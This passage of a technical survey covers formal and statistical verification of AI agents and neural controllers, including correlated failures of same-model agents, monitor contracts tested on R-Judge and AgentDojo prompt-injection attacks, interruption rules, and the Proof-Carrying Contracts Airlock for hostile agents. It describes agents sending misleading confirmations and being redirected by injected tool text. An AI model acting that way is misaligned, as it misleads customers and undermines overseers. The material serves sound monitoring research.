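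When both agents used the same model, the first failed 39.4% of tasks and the second failed 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Both failed on 36.3%, which is 90% of the tasks that at least one agent failed. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the association between their failures, measured by odds ratios, but it remained strong. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference, contrary to the group's prediction. Part of the association could come from the second agent receiving bad work from the first, but it also appeared in two other arrangements where the agents never saw each other's output.

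The direction of the error depends on how the agents are combined. For two agents,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov,

where Cov is the covariance of their successes, which is positive when they tend to fail on the same tasks. Bhardwaj and his co-authors prove this and a version for longer chains. If the task needs both agents, multiplication is therefore too pessimistic. In the same-model pair, the product is 38%, while both agents actually succeeded on 60% of tasks. If the shop instead relies on one agent to catch the other's failures, multiplication is too optimistic. It puts the chance that at least one of the two succeeds at 85%, and the data put it at 64%. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the agent under review adds little.

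These were small models with high failure rates. In a further test, the first agent, grok-4.5, failed only 1.7% of tasks and the second agent failed 5.9%. The published overlap implies that the second agent failed practically every task that the first did. The second agent worked from the first one's output in this test, so bad handoffs may explain the overlap.

The steps of a single agent share even more than two copies of a model do, since they have the same weights and the same conversation. Their errors are therefore unlikely to be independent, and the 0.37 for a hundred steps is probably too low for many agents. But this is inferred from experiments on pairs, which is not enough evidence to certify an agent.

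### Bounds without independence

The union bound does not assume independence, but its guarantee weakens as the number of parts grows. For the chain of five agents and four handoffs, it gives 1 − 5 × 0.05 − 4 × 0.02 = 0.67, only a little below the product of 0.71. For four agents that each succeed with probability 0.75, it gives zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore measure how often each agent succeeds and how often each pair or triple succeeds on the same task. A linear program then finds the lowest probability that all agents succeed under any joint distribution compatible with these frequencies, allowing for sampling error. On 717 tasks with four agents, this certified a probability of at least 0.25 using single agents and pairs, and at least 0.41 once triples were included. All four agents succeeded on 53% of the tasks.

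If the whole system has run end to end on the same tasks, a simpler method is to count the successful runs. For 53% success over 717 runs, the standard exact interval gives a lower bound of about 0.50. This is nearly always the method to use for a single agent with complete logs, because it requires only that the runs be independent draws from the same distribution, and the steps within a run may depend on each other in any way.

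A confidence bound computed from a fitted statistical model of the dependence can be wrong even when the model matches every single and pairwise frequency. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which such a model gives a joint success probability of 0.39 when the true value is 0.33. The supposed 95% bound was valid 36% of the time with 250 simulated tasks and 1% of the time with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

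An ordinary 95% bound assumes a sample size chosen beforehand, so its confidence level may not hold if a team watches results come in and stops testing once they look good. The sequel instead uses a running score that starts at 1. To certify a success rate above 0.8, one can multiply the score by 1.125 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure, and issue the certificate when it reaches 20. If the chance of success on each trial is at most 0.8, whatever the earlier results, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Twenty-six successes in a row are enough for a certificate, and each failure adds about six to the number of successes needed. In simulations with the true success rate exactly at the threshold, at most 4.7% of streams received a false certificate in any of the six settings tried.

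Once the score has crossed the line, the certificate stays issued, even through the 340 consecutive failures that the group fed it as a test. This is mathematically correct because the 5% covers the whole history. The crossing refutes the hypothesis that the success rate was at most 0.8 on every task, but it doesn't show that the rate is above 0.8 today. The group also ties each certificate to the mix of tasks, the model versions and the arrangement of agents under which it was obtained, so a model update voids it.

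### Sub-policies joined by entry and exit conditions

Developers can train a separate policy for each stage of a long task and join the stages by conditions on the state, instead of testing the whole task at once. Klukas and Neary's contracts give each stage i an entry condition Eᵢ, an exit condition Xᵢ, a time limit and a success probability pᵢ. From *every* state that satisfies Eᵢ, the policy must reach a state satisfying Xᵢ within the limit with probability at least pᵢ. Each exit condition must imply the next entry condition, as ABC also requires of a handoff.

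The total then follows without any independence assumption. A run of m stages fails only if some stage is the first to fail. Stage i can be the first to fail only if all the earlier ones succeeded, in which case it started from a state satisfying Eᵢ, and from there it fails with probability at most 1 − pᵢ. Adding up the stages gives

P(the task fails) ≤ (1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₘ).

Multiplying the conditional success probabilities gives the slightly better bound P(success) ≥ p₁p₂…pₘ. But the sum is useful for dividing an allowed failure rate among the stages. A shop that tolerates 4% failures over four stages can allow 1% for each, or 3% for the hardest stage and 1% in total for the other three.

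This argument doesn't need the stages to be independent, because each policy's guarantee holds from every entry state. Suppose instead that the payment policy succeeds from 99% of its entry states and always fails from the other 1%. It scores 0.99 when tested on random entry states, but if the approval policy always finishes in one of the bad states, the combined task never succeeds. An average success rate is safe to use only if testers measure it on the states that the earlier stages produce, and retraining an earlier stage changes those states. The state must also contain everything that affects the next policy, which for a language model includes the conversation so far.

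Exit conditions don't directly constrain what happens between exits, but they can still guarantee some mid-task rules. If the approval stage must exit with an approval on file and no money ever paid out, a run that passes through this exit has obeyed the order rule so far, because the total of all payouts never falls. But a payment stage can pay 500 dollars, take 460 back, and still meet the exit condition "the customer holds 40 dollars and a confirmation". The remedy is to count a stage as successful only if it reaches its exit *and* breaks no rule on the way, so that pᵢ covers both.

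A single success probability per stage still does not separate harmless failures from harmful ones. A stage with pᵢ = 0.99 may do anything in the remaining 1% of runs, from timing out while asking for the order number to emptying the account. A contract that must separate these failures needs two probabilities per stage, a modest one for finishing and a much higher one for breaking no hard rule.

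### Proving one part and testing the rest

ScenicProver combines probabilities with the assume-guarantee contracts of earlier sections. A program in the language Scenic defines a distribution over environments, such as traffic scenes, and a simulator turns each scene into a finite run. The contracts are written in an extended form of LTLf. Evidence that a component meets its contract can come from simulated tests, a machine-checked proof, or an outside assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool tracks which evidence supports each claim and combines the evidence into a bound for the whole system.

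In the braking example, the car estimates the distance to the car ahead as the median of three sensor readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a trained network, has no guarantee. When both manufacturers' conditions hold, the radar and laser readings are within the permitted error. The median equals one of these two readings or lies between them, so it is also within the permitted error, whatever the network outputs. Vin and colleagues prove this part and use their simulations for the remaining conditions.

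In a made-up example, 1,000 simulated runs without a violation let testers say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.3%. If a proof covers 60% of the scenes and all 1,000 runs come from the other 40%, the 0.3% bound applies only to that 40%, so the overall failure rate is at most 0.12%. Vin and colleagues report that, for both the braking system and a drone, their method gave stronger guarantees than testing the whole system with the same amount of computing. Their bounds depend on the Scenic program matching real traffic, on the simulator, and on the manufacturers' specifications. If the radar falls short of its specification, the proof about the median no longer applies, and testers have no simulated runs of the scenes it was meant to cover.

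## What predicates can and cannot describe

Every guarantee so far, whether proved or estimated, is a formula over predicates such as "a refund occurs" or "total ≤ 50". A pericondition cannot refer to internal state, and these formulas also leave out several other things that a shop may care about, even when a monitor evaluates every predicate correctly.

### Messages that mislead

Suppose an order cost 90 dollars, and the agent refunds 40 dollars after getting approval. It then writes to the customer, "We have refunded your order in full." The contract counts this message as the *confirm* event, so the agent has met its duty.

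ContrAgent's predicates test which tool the agent called, whether an argument or message matches a pattern, how often something has happened, and what permissions the caller holds. For example, a pattern could require a refund confirmation to contain the amount refunded. That would catch a confirmation without the amount, but it would miss "We have refunded 40 dollars, which is the full price" if the agent did refund 40 dollars but the full price was higher.

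Xiao and colleagues measured how much such predicates can detect on R-Judge, a collection of 571 recorded agent sessions (301 unsafe and 270 safe) covering ten types of risk. They derived contracts from R-Judge's own list of risks and applied them to the recordings. Averaged over several trials, precision was 97.0% and recall 87.0%, or about 262 unsafe sessions detected, 39 missed, and 8 safe sessions wrongly flagged. The F₁ score was 91.8%, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o and about 89% for the human baseline.

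Most unsafe behaviour in this collection was visible in the structure of the session. The group describes the missed sessions as semantic rather than procedural, and says a deterministic check of tool calls cannot decide them. Recall may be lower where nobody has listed the risks beforehand.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text that tools return, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it give the attacker's answer in its reply. The remaining 18% led to tool calls with legitimate arguments. In the refund example, such an attack would be an email that persuades the agent to pay a real customer a permitted amount for a false reason.

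### Predicates that a robot has to learn

The refund predicates read stored data. A robot has no database field for "the cup is held", so the contract's predicate has to be the output of a trained classifier that infers this from camera images and other sensor readings.

*Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents PACTS, a system that generates a robot's actions together with the predicates' expected truth values. For J predicates over the next H steps, the model outputs an H × J table of numbers between 0 and 1, called a *predicate-belief trajectory*. Each number is the model's confidence that a given predicate will be true at a given step. The training data consists of demonstrations with every predicate labeled true or false at every step. To act, the model starts from random noise and refines the actions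 and beliefs together. The robot carries out the first few actions and observes the result, then the model generates new actions and beliefs.

A planner needs definite truth values to choose the next skill, so PACTS counts a belief above 0.5 as true. In one simulated run, the robot had opened a door and was aligning a block when the experimenters closed the door. The system detected the change from its beliefs, reopened the door, and finished the task.

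The group compared PACTS with separate models for actions and predicates, using two training methods and two network designs. On a two-dimensional block-pushing task, PACTS had the best predicate scores in all four combinations. In the strongest combination, its accuracy was 93.8%, against 79.4% for the separate predicate model. On two simulated kitchen tasks, PACTS had the higher predicate F₁ score in two of the four combinations and the higher task reward in only one, with seven test runs per task. Its best accuracy on the kitchen tasks was 90.7%.

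Suppose a more accurate classifier errs in 2% of checks, independently each time, and checks a robot 50 times as it carries a cup. As with per-step compliance, the probabilities multiply, so the chance that all 50 results are correct is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. A condition on the final state needs only one check, which has a 98% chance of being correct.

| Condition | How the monitor reaches a wrong verdict | Probability |
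|---|---|---|
| The cup is held at every check | The robot never drops it, but at least one check reports a drop | 64% |
| The cup is held at some check | The robot never grasps it, but at least one check reports a grasp | 64% |
| The cup is held at the end | The last check is wrong | 2% |

More checks make an invariant stricter than its author intended, because each check can raise a false alarm. They also make a real violation harder to miss. If the robot drops the cup and it stays dropped for five checks, the monitor misses this only if all five are wrong. A condition that needs to hold only once becomes looser than intended, because a single false report of a grasp satisfies it permanently.

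Errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. An object may block the camera's view for many checks in a row, and Quartey and colleagues list occlusion and long tasks among the situations in which PACTS can still fail. PACTS also gets its beliefs from the model that chooses the actions, so an image that causes a wrong action may cause a wrong belief as well. For the next step, the planner uses truth values that the model predicted before that step's image arrived. A separate classifier that sees the new image would give a contract monitor more reliable truth values.

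### Treating two customers alike

Suppose the shop requires that customers whose cases differ only in the customer's name receive the same refund. Ms Adams receives 40 dollars for a broken lamp. Nobody can tell from her run whether the agent has followed the rule, because that depends on what Mr Brown would receive for the same lamp.

Clarkson and Schneider introduced the concept of a *hyperproperty* for rules of this kind. Safety and liveness properties are *trace properties*, sets of runs that must contain every run a system can produce. A hyperproperty, as *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines it, is a set H of *sets* of runs, and a system with the set of possible runs T satisfies it if T ∈ H. Every trace property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, which contains all the subsets of P. Equal treatment is the hyperproperty

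{T : for all runs r and r′ in T, if r and r′ have the same case facts, they have the same refund}

where "case facts" means everything about the case except the customer's name.

No trace property is equivalent to it. To see why, consider three agents that handle the lamp case:

- The generous agent pays both customers 40 dollars.
- The strict agent pays neither of them.
- The biased agent pays Adams 40 dollars and Brown nothing.

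Suppose some set P expressed equal treatment. The generous and strict agents each treat the customers alike, so P must contain all their runs. But the biased agent's run with Adams is also a run of the generous agent, and its run with Brown is also a run of the strict agent. All the biased agent's runs are therefore in P, so it passes even though it treats the customers differently, which contradicts the supposition.

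The guarantee in an assume-guarantee contract is a set of runs, like P, and a reactive contract also tests each observation separately, so neither can state the equal-treatment rule. A shop can sometimes avoid the problem with a stronger rule that fixes the outcome, such as "a broken lamp earns a refund of 40 dollars". This rule is a predicate on single runs and implies equal treatment, but it removes the agent's discretion.

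Security researchers call rules of this form *non-interference*. A simple version in *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) requires any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same observable output, so secret inputs cannot affect the output. In the refund example, the customer's name corresponds to the secret input.

Such comparisons can also apply at the end of the task or during it. *Calculational Design of Hyperlogics by Abstract Interpretation* (2024) defines non-interference by comparing only the first and last states of two runs. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) uses HyperLTL, a temporal logic that quantifies over runs and can compare them step by step. If both customers receive 40 dollars but Brown must first answer six extra questions, only a step-by-step comparison detects the difference.

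*Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) explains that non-interference is a *2-safety* property, meaning that two finite runs can refute it. One finite prefix of a run is enough to refute an ordinary safety property, as *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) notes. To look for a violation of non-interference, a tester can submit the same case under two names and compare the results.

This test assumes that an agent always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often don't, so even two runs with Adams's name may differ. For programs with random choices, researchers use a weaker condition, generalised non-interference. In the refund example, it requires that for any two runs r and r′, there is a possible run with the case facts and refund of r and the customer of r′. No finite number of logs can refute this, because the required run might still occur. The condition is also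 too weak for the shop. An agent that pays Adams 99% of the time and Brown 1% of the time satisfies it, since either outcome is possible for both. The shop would have to compare how often the agent pays each customer, which requires a statistical test over many runs.

### What the agent would do if stopped

Equal treatment depends partly on what would have happened if the customer had been someone else. Questions about interruption also concern runs that did not take place. For example, if a supervisor were about to stop the agent after it had refunded 40 dollars but before it confirmed, would it send the confirmation first, stop at once, or start another refund?

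The refund contract has no event for being stopped. If the session is cut off at this point, the run simply ends with a confirmation outstanding, which the contract counts as the agent's failure. To say something more useful, the author has to add an event *stop* and rules such as

always (stop → always ¬refund)
always (refund → eventually (confirm ∨ stop))

The first forbids refunds after a stop. The second replaces the old duty to confirm with one that no longer applies if a stop comes first. In a reactive contract, the author can also add "stop ∉ ref′" to the pericondition, which requires the agent to be ready to accept a stop whenever it is waiting. LTLf has no counterpart for this requirement or for the readiness to confirm.

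Adding the event turns the question about one run into a condition on all runs that contain a stop. A proof about all possible runs then covers this condition, but tests cover it only if someone stops the agent during testing. The first formula is trivially true in any run without a stop, so passing a thousand such runs is no evidence of how the agent reacts to being stopped. Testers should also vary when they stop the agent, since one that stops safely before a refund may not stop safely in the middle of it. For a robot carrying hot coffee, the contract also has to define stopping, because cutting the power could make the robot drop the cup.

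*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes stopping part of the contract. A program called the Airlock sits between an agent and its tools. Between tool calls, the Airlock runs a *control step* that checks whether it is safe to keep waiting. If waiting could break the contract, for instance because a deadline is close, the control step takes corrective action or terminates the contract. In the paper's main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a trip for a family, and termination returns the family's deposit. The contract's conditions must also hold during termination.

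This covers only stops that the Airlock carries out. If a machine pauses halfway through a payment, the model of the payment tool must include whatever can happen during the pause. If it doesn't, the system needs another protection, such as a permission that expires unless the Airlock renews it.

### The specification and the world

The order rule requires an *approve* event before every refund. The shop wants a supervisor to consider each case before money leaves. If the supervisor approves every request without reading it, the agent can satisfy the rule in every run even though nobody has considered any of the refunds.

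Ciliberto and colleagues draw on work by Jackson (1995) and by Zave and Jackson (1997), who distinguish a *specification*, which a machine can be built to meet, from a *requirement* about the world in which the machine operates. The two are connected by an argument of the form

specification ∧ facts about the world ⇒ requirement

In the refund example, the missing fact is that an *approve* event appears only after a supervisor has considered the case, and no monitor that reads events can check this.

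In Proof-Carrying Contracts, an agent has to prove that each tool call respects the specification before the call can run. Let C be the contract's conditions on the recorded state, and v the part of that state that the agent can see. Each tool has a model D, where D(i, s, s′) means that a call with input i starting in state s may pass through state s′. The agent must prove that for every active state s that satisfies C and looks like v,

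- the model allows at least one s′, and
- every s′ that the model allows satisfies C.

s′ includes the states during the call as well as the final one, so C is a mid-task guarantee. The proof must also allow for changes that control steps can make before the call starts. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and refuses the call if the proof is wrong.

Suppose the agent has already spent 20 of its 50 dollars, and the payment provider may charge a fee of up to 2 dollars. The agent can prove that refund(25) is allowed, because the total cannot exceed 47 dollars, but it cannot prove that refund(30) is allowed, because the total could reach 52.

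These proofs concern the records. Ciliberto and colleagues add two assumptions to draw conclusions about the world. Let w be the actual situation, and let ρ(w, s) mean that the record s is a valid description of w.

- *Fidelity*: the record is a valid description when the contract starts, and every operation keeps it so.
- *Adequacy*: ρ(w, s) ∧ C(s) ⇒ Safe(w), where Safe is the protection that the parties want.

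For the spending limit, the payment tool can enter the maximum cost of each payment in a protected register before sending the instruction. If the provider never charges more than this, the recorded total is always at least the real one, so if the recorded total is at most 50 dollars, the real total is too. If the provider adds a hidden fee, the real total may reach 51 dollars even though every proof is correct, because fidelity has failed.

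Under these two assumptions and four others, the group proves that Safe holds from the start of the contract until it closes. The other four are that the proof checker is sound, the tool models cover everything that can happen during a call, the control step starts the contract correctly and preserves its conditions, and the Airlock runs as specified. If the agent also has no way to act except through the Airlock, the result holds for every agent, including a hostile one, without any assumption about a trained policy's weights or motives.

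It does need assumptions about many other things, and Ciliberto and colleagues propose recording how the parties deal with each one. The parties can prove an assumption from more specific conditions, make a named party responsible for it, reduce the risk by testing or monitoring, or accept the risk. For instance, the payment provider might take responsibility for respecting the charge limit. The group stresses that this establishes who answers for a failure but does not replace evidence that the provider respects the limit.

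Adequacy is the hardest assumption to settle, because a proof that C implies Safe does not show that Safe is what the parties want. In one of the group's examples, a contract requires a flight and a hotel but not that their dates match. An agent could prove every call correct and still arrange a useless trip. The group suggests using AI agents to search for such outcomes before the parties sign. It has not yet evaluated this idea or whether agents can find the required proofs quickly enough in practice.

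### Would a richer vocabulary help?

Authors can add better predicates, and Proof-Carrying Contracts already allows this for questions of meaning. The parties may appoint an *expert*, such as a particular language model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its answer as true. In the travel contract, the agent may book a hotel only if the expert has rated it at least 7 out of 10. The Airlock stores the rating, so the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one. But the contract guarantees only that the hotel received this rating, not that it is good, and a hotel could write its description to get a high rating.

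Predicates that use a language model detect more. Xiao and colleagues report that AgentAuditor, which gives a language-model judge relevant past cases, performed better than ContrAgent on R-Judge. But such a judge is also a learned classifier, so its errors accumulate if it checks every step. A shop could reduce this accumulation by using the judge only where meaning matters most, for example once for each confirmation message, and leaving the order rule and the limit to deterministic checks.

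Graded predicates help with perception. With a cutoff of 0.5, beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as true, but a robot that keeps the number can look again when it is unsure. If errors are independent and the monitor reports a dropped cup only after two consecutive checks agree, the chance of a false alarm over 50 checks falls from 64% to at most 2%, because there are 49 consecutive pairs and each is wrong with probability 0.0004. The monitor will then miss a drop that lasts for only one check. If something hides the cup for ten checks, the second look may repeat the first error. Somebody still has to choose a threshold for decisions with only two outcomes, such as whether to pay a refund.

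Better tools already exist for comparing runs. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) shows how to build monitors that read a fixed set of runs together and cover all *hypersafety* properties, which are those that a finite set of prefixes can refute. Testers with a simulator can give such a monitor pairs of cases that differ only in the customer's name. Real customers rarely bring identical cases, so anyone monitoring live sessions must decide which differences matter.

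These additions help only if someone has written the rule. Xiao and colleagues' contracts detected 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. Replacing the most influential predicate with its true value in every run raised detection only to 75.4%. The group attributes the remaining misses to gaps in the contracts rather than to wrongly evaluated predicates. The predicates were simple, such as whether a call had succeeded, and the group expects correct evaluation to matter more for predicates about content. The trip with mismatched dates is the same kind of gap. If the bookings already record their dates, closing it requires no new predicate, only a clause that compares them.

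## Proving that a trained network meets a contract

Even when a contract is complete and its predicates are accurate, a proof that the trained network meets it is still needed, and that proof has to start from the network's weights. Researchers have produced such proofs for small networks that control machines. Mid-task and final guarantees need different arguments.

### Invariants and shrinking quantities

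The standard proof of a mid-task guarantee uses an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. If the invariant implies the guarantee, the guarantee holds at every point of every run, whether or not the run ends.

The guarantee is often too weak to be the invariant. Suppose a hand-written refund routine has a variable *remaining*, initially 50, pays only amounts up to *remaining*, and subtracts each payment from it. The total paid never exceeds 50 dollars. But "total ≤ 50" is not an invariant, because from a state with a total of 40 and 50 remaining, the routine could pay another 50. No run reaches that state, but the induction has to cover every state that satisfies the condition. The stronger condition "total + remaining = 50, and remaining is not negative" excludes that state and is an invariant.

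An invariant can also show what will be true if the task ends, but it cannot show that a run ever reaches its goal. Proving that requires a *ranking argument*, which uses a quantity that never falls below zero and that every step lowers by at least a fixed amount c until the goal is reached. If the quantity starts at V, the run reaches the goal within V/c steps. For the fixed script that waits for approval, refunds and confirms, the number of events left is such a quantity. It falls from three to zero, provided the environment takes part in each event.

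A numerical example needs both arguments. Let the state be a number x that starts within 1 of zero. Each step reduces its distance from zero to half or less and then adds an error of at most 0.1, so the next value x′ satisfies

|x′| ≤ |x|/2 + 0.1

If |x| is at most 1, then |x′| is at most 0.6. The bound |x| ≤ 1 is therefore an invariant, which proves the mid-task guarantee that x stays within 1 of zero throughout.

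Applying the bound repeatedly gives 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25, 0.225 and so on, or 0.2 + 0.8/2ⁿ after n steps. This proves that x stays within 0.25 from step 4 on, so a final guarantee of 0.25 holds for any task that ends at step 4 or later. If the task ends at step 2, the proven bound is only 0.4.

A ranking argument reaches a similar conclusion without a formula for the whole sequence, which is rarely available for a real system. While |x| is above 0.25, each step lowers it by more than 0.25/2 − 0.1 = 0.025. It has to fall by at most 0.75 to reach 0.25, so it gets there within 30 steps, a much looser deadline than 4 steps. The argument also needs an invariant to show that |x| then stays at or below 0.25. The condition |x| ≤ 0.25 is itself an invariant, because when it holds, the next value of |x| is at most 0.25/2 + 0.1 = 0.225.

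The same bound cannot prove "within 0.15", because it keeps falling but never goes below 0.2. This is why a ranking argument requires a fixed minimum decrease. The failed proof does not show that the guarantee is false, since x is within 0.15 after three steps if the errors are all zero. But if x starts at 1 and the error is always +0.1, x stays above 0.2 forever. The bound allows both systems, so it cannot prove this final guarantee, although it does prove the mid-task one.

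### A network as communicating processes

To use such arguments with a reactive contract, one must first express the network in the contract's terms. A group at the University of York has done this in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software. A RoboChart model consists of a robotic platform, which represents the hardware, and controllers that exchange events with it. Engineers normally define the controllers with state machines. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) applies RoboChart to a mail delivery robot and an underwater vehicle's safety monitor, among other systems.

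*Modelling and Verifying Robotic Software that uses Neural Networks* (Attala, Cavalcanti and Woodcock, 2023) added a controller defined by a trained network. It uses fully connected networks, in which every node receives the results of all nodes in the previous layer. A node multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to the total. For example, a node with two inputs of 1, weights of 0.5 and a bias of 0.75 outputs 1.75.

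The translation turns this calculation into processes that exchange events:

1. For each input of a node, a small process receives the value, multiplies it by the weight and passes it on.
2. A collator process adds up these products and the bias, applies ReLU, and sends the result as an event.
3. All the nodes of a layer run in parallel, and so do all the layers. The events that one layer sends are the ones that the next layer receives.
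4. The model hides the internal events, so the rest of the software sees only the network's inputs and outputs.

The processes can run in many orders, but the group proved that the order of the internal calculations does not affect the outputs. A proof can therefore use a simpler model that evaluates the nodes one at a time.

In 2025, Attala, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Algebraic Semantics for Verifying Intelligent Robotic Control Software*, moved the translation to Circus and automated it. They also included the scaling of inputs and outputs that networks usually need. Since Circus programs have reactive contracts, so does the network. For one cycle, in which it reads its inputs and calculates its outputs, the contract is:

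- Precondition: true, because a network cannot diverge.
- Pericondition: either some inputs are missing and the network does not refuse the next one, or all have arrived and it does not refuse the event that carries the next node's result.
- Postcondition: all inputs have arrived, and the trace contains every node's result up to the last output.

The pericondition covers waiting within a single cycle, which may last a fraction of a second. A guarantee about the robot's whole task has to cover many cycles and what the robot does between them.

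### Conformance to a conventional controller

The York method requires an existing controller that the network will replace, and uses it as the specification. This controller must be cyclic and memoryless, meaning that in each cycle it reads all its inputs before producing any output, and it carries nothing over to the next cycle.

Ordinary refinement requires the network to produce exactly the same outputs, which a trained network rarely does. Attala et al. therefore allow a tolerance ε.

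The network *conforms* to the controller if it refines a version of the controller whose output values may differ by up to ε. Everything else must match exactly, including the order of events and the network's readiness for each input.

As with refinement, Attala and colleagues split conformance into one condition on the periconditions and one on the postconditions. The output value matters to both, first as an event that the waiting network is ready for, and then as an event that has happened. The group proved that both conditions follow from a single inequality:

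for all inputs x, |network(x) − controller(x)| ≤ ε

The inequality mentions no traces, refusals or waiting. It is a question about one function, which specialised tools can answer.

Conformance, unlike refinement, is not transitive. If one network is within 0.05 of a second, and the second is within 0.05 of a controller, the first may be 0.1 away from the controller. Attala (2023) warns of this in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, and also warns that conformance of the parts does not in general imply conformance of the whole. The 2025 paper uses a revised definition and does rely on an inference from part to whole, from the conformance of one cycle to that of the endlessly repeated cycle.

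### Dividing the proof between Isabelle and Marabou

The proof assistant Isabelle handles the contracts and events, and Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, handles the inequality. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), Marabou turns a question about a network into a set of constraints and solves them. The York group uses it to search for an input that violates the inequality. If Marabou finds one, developers can retrain the network with that input. If it finds that the constraints have no solution, the inequality holds for every input in the range.

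ReLU suits this method because each node either passes its sum on unchanged or outputs zero. Once the solver fixes which of the two each node does, the whole network is a linear formula.

Marabou cannot directly compare a network with another function over all real inputs, so the group divides the input range into intervals. This works if the controller is monotonic, for example if its output never falls as the input rises. Suppose the controller returns its input unchanged, the tolerance is 0.085, and the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.51. The query then asks for an input in this interval for which the network's output is

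- at most 0.51 − 0.085 = 0.425, or
- at least 0.50 + 0.085 = 0.585.

If there is none, the output lies between 0.425 and 0.585 throughout the interval, so it is within 0.085 of the controller's. The actual queries add a margin of one millionth because Marabou cannot express strict inequalities. A smaller tolerance requires narrower intervals, since the controller's output must change by less than 2ε within each one.

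The result depends on Marabou being correct. Marabou can produce a proof for each query that has no solution, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a separate, formally verified program that checks these proofs. The checker accepted all 90 proofs from a robot navigation benchmark. The York group describes reconstructing such proofs inside Isabelle as a further step towards integrating Isabelle with Marabou.

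### What the Segway proof covers

The group's case study is the software of a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Three controllers calculate corrections for its angle, speed and rotation, and a state machine combines them into motor speeds. The network replaces only the angle controller.

Controllers of this type are called PID controllers, after the three terms they can add up, which are proportional to the current error, the accumulated error (the integral) and the change in the error (the derivative). The angle controller is named AnglePID in the model but has no integral term. It calculates P × error + D × change, where P and D are constants. An integral term would require the controller to keep memory from one cycle to the next, which the method does not allow.

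The network has two inputs, one hidden node and one output node, so training sets only three weights and two biases. With the values in Attala's thesis, and both inputs scaled to between 0 and 1, the calculation simplifies to

max(0, 0.915 × error + 0.099 × change − 0.014)

The hidden node's ReLU has no effect in this range because its weights and bias are all positive. The network is therefore nearly the same kind of formula as the controller it replaces, with learned coefficients.

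Attala and colleagues used 100 intervals to prove conformance with a tolerance of 0.085 on values scaled to between 0 and 1. Properties of the original software then carry over to the network with a tolerance. The group had proved that, in the original, both motor speeds equal the measured angle times P if the angle is within its limits and all the other constants are zero. A programmer can set D to zero in the original but not in a trained network, whose weights are fixed. The property therefore carries over only to a network that conforms to the controller with those same constants.

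The group did not prove that the Segway stays upright. The model covers the control software, which takes sensor readings as input, and has no equations for how the vehicle tips or how the motors move it. Whether an error of 8.5% in every cycle would make the vehicle fall depends on those equations.

The proof also treats all values as exact real numbers, while a deployed network rounds them. The rounding matters little here. Attala ran implementations in Java, C++ and Python on 30,000 inputs and observed a maximum error of one millionth.

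### From one network call to the whole loop

The example with x shows how to get from a property of one network call to a property of the task. Suppose x is a vehicle's deviation from its course, the network's output u corrects it, and the wind adds a disturbance d of at most 0.05 in either direction:

x′ = x + u + d

A conventional controller would choose u = −x/2. Suppose Marabou has shown that the network's output is within 0.05 of this value for all x between −1 and 1. Then x′ is x/2 plus a network error and a disturbance, each at most 0.05 in magnitude. This gives the earlier bound |x′| ≤ |x|/2 + 0.1, so both proofs hold.

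The network property alone implies nothing about x′, which also depends on the equation and the wind limit. The argument also needs the invariant, because Marabou checked the network only for x between −1 and 1. If x could leave this range, the network might output anything.

The tolerance also affects the two guarantees differently:

| Network's tolerance | x stays within 1 | Value the bound approaches | x ends within 0.15 |
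|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Proved | 0.14 | Proved from step 7 on |
| 0.05 | Proved | 0.20 | Not proved |
| 0.40 | Proved | 0.90 | Not proved |
| 0.50 | Not proved | – | Not proved |

In this system, a crude network can meet the mid-task guarantee, but the final guarantee requires an accurate one. In other systems, the mid-task guarantee can be the harder one to meet. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes networks trained to dock a spacecraft. In 4,000 simulated trials per network design, even small networks learned to dock reliably, but staying safe on the way was harder, and larger networks did not solve that problem.

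When no simple inequality is available, *reachability analysis* calculates a set for each step that contains every state the system could be in after that step. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the mid-task guarantee holds for every step calculated. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), the main difficulty is passing a set of states through the network's nonlinear functions. The methods it surveys approximate the result with a larger set, and some use a looser approximation to run faster.

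A set that is too large can make the proof fail. For x between −1 and 1, the network's output u lies between −0.55 and 0.55. A proof that uses only this range has to allow for x = 1 together with u = 0.55, which gives a bound of 1.6 for the next state. The network never outputs 0.55 at x = 1, because it pushes x back towards zero. But the range doesn't include that information, so the proof can't even show that x stays within 1.

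### Certificates for reaching a goal safely

Another approach is to look for a function of the state that proves the guarantee, instead of following the runs step by step. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) describes a *barrier certificate* as a function that separates all reachable states from all unsafe ones. In the example, |x| works because it is at most 1 at the start, no step raises it above 1, and it is above 1 in every unsafe state. A barrier certificate is thus an invariant in the form of a function.

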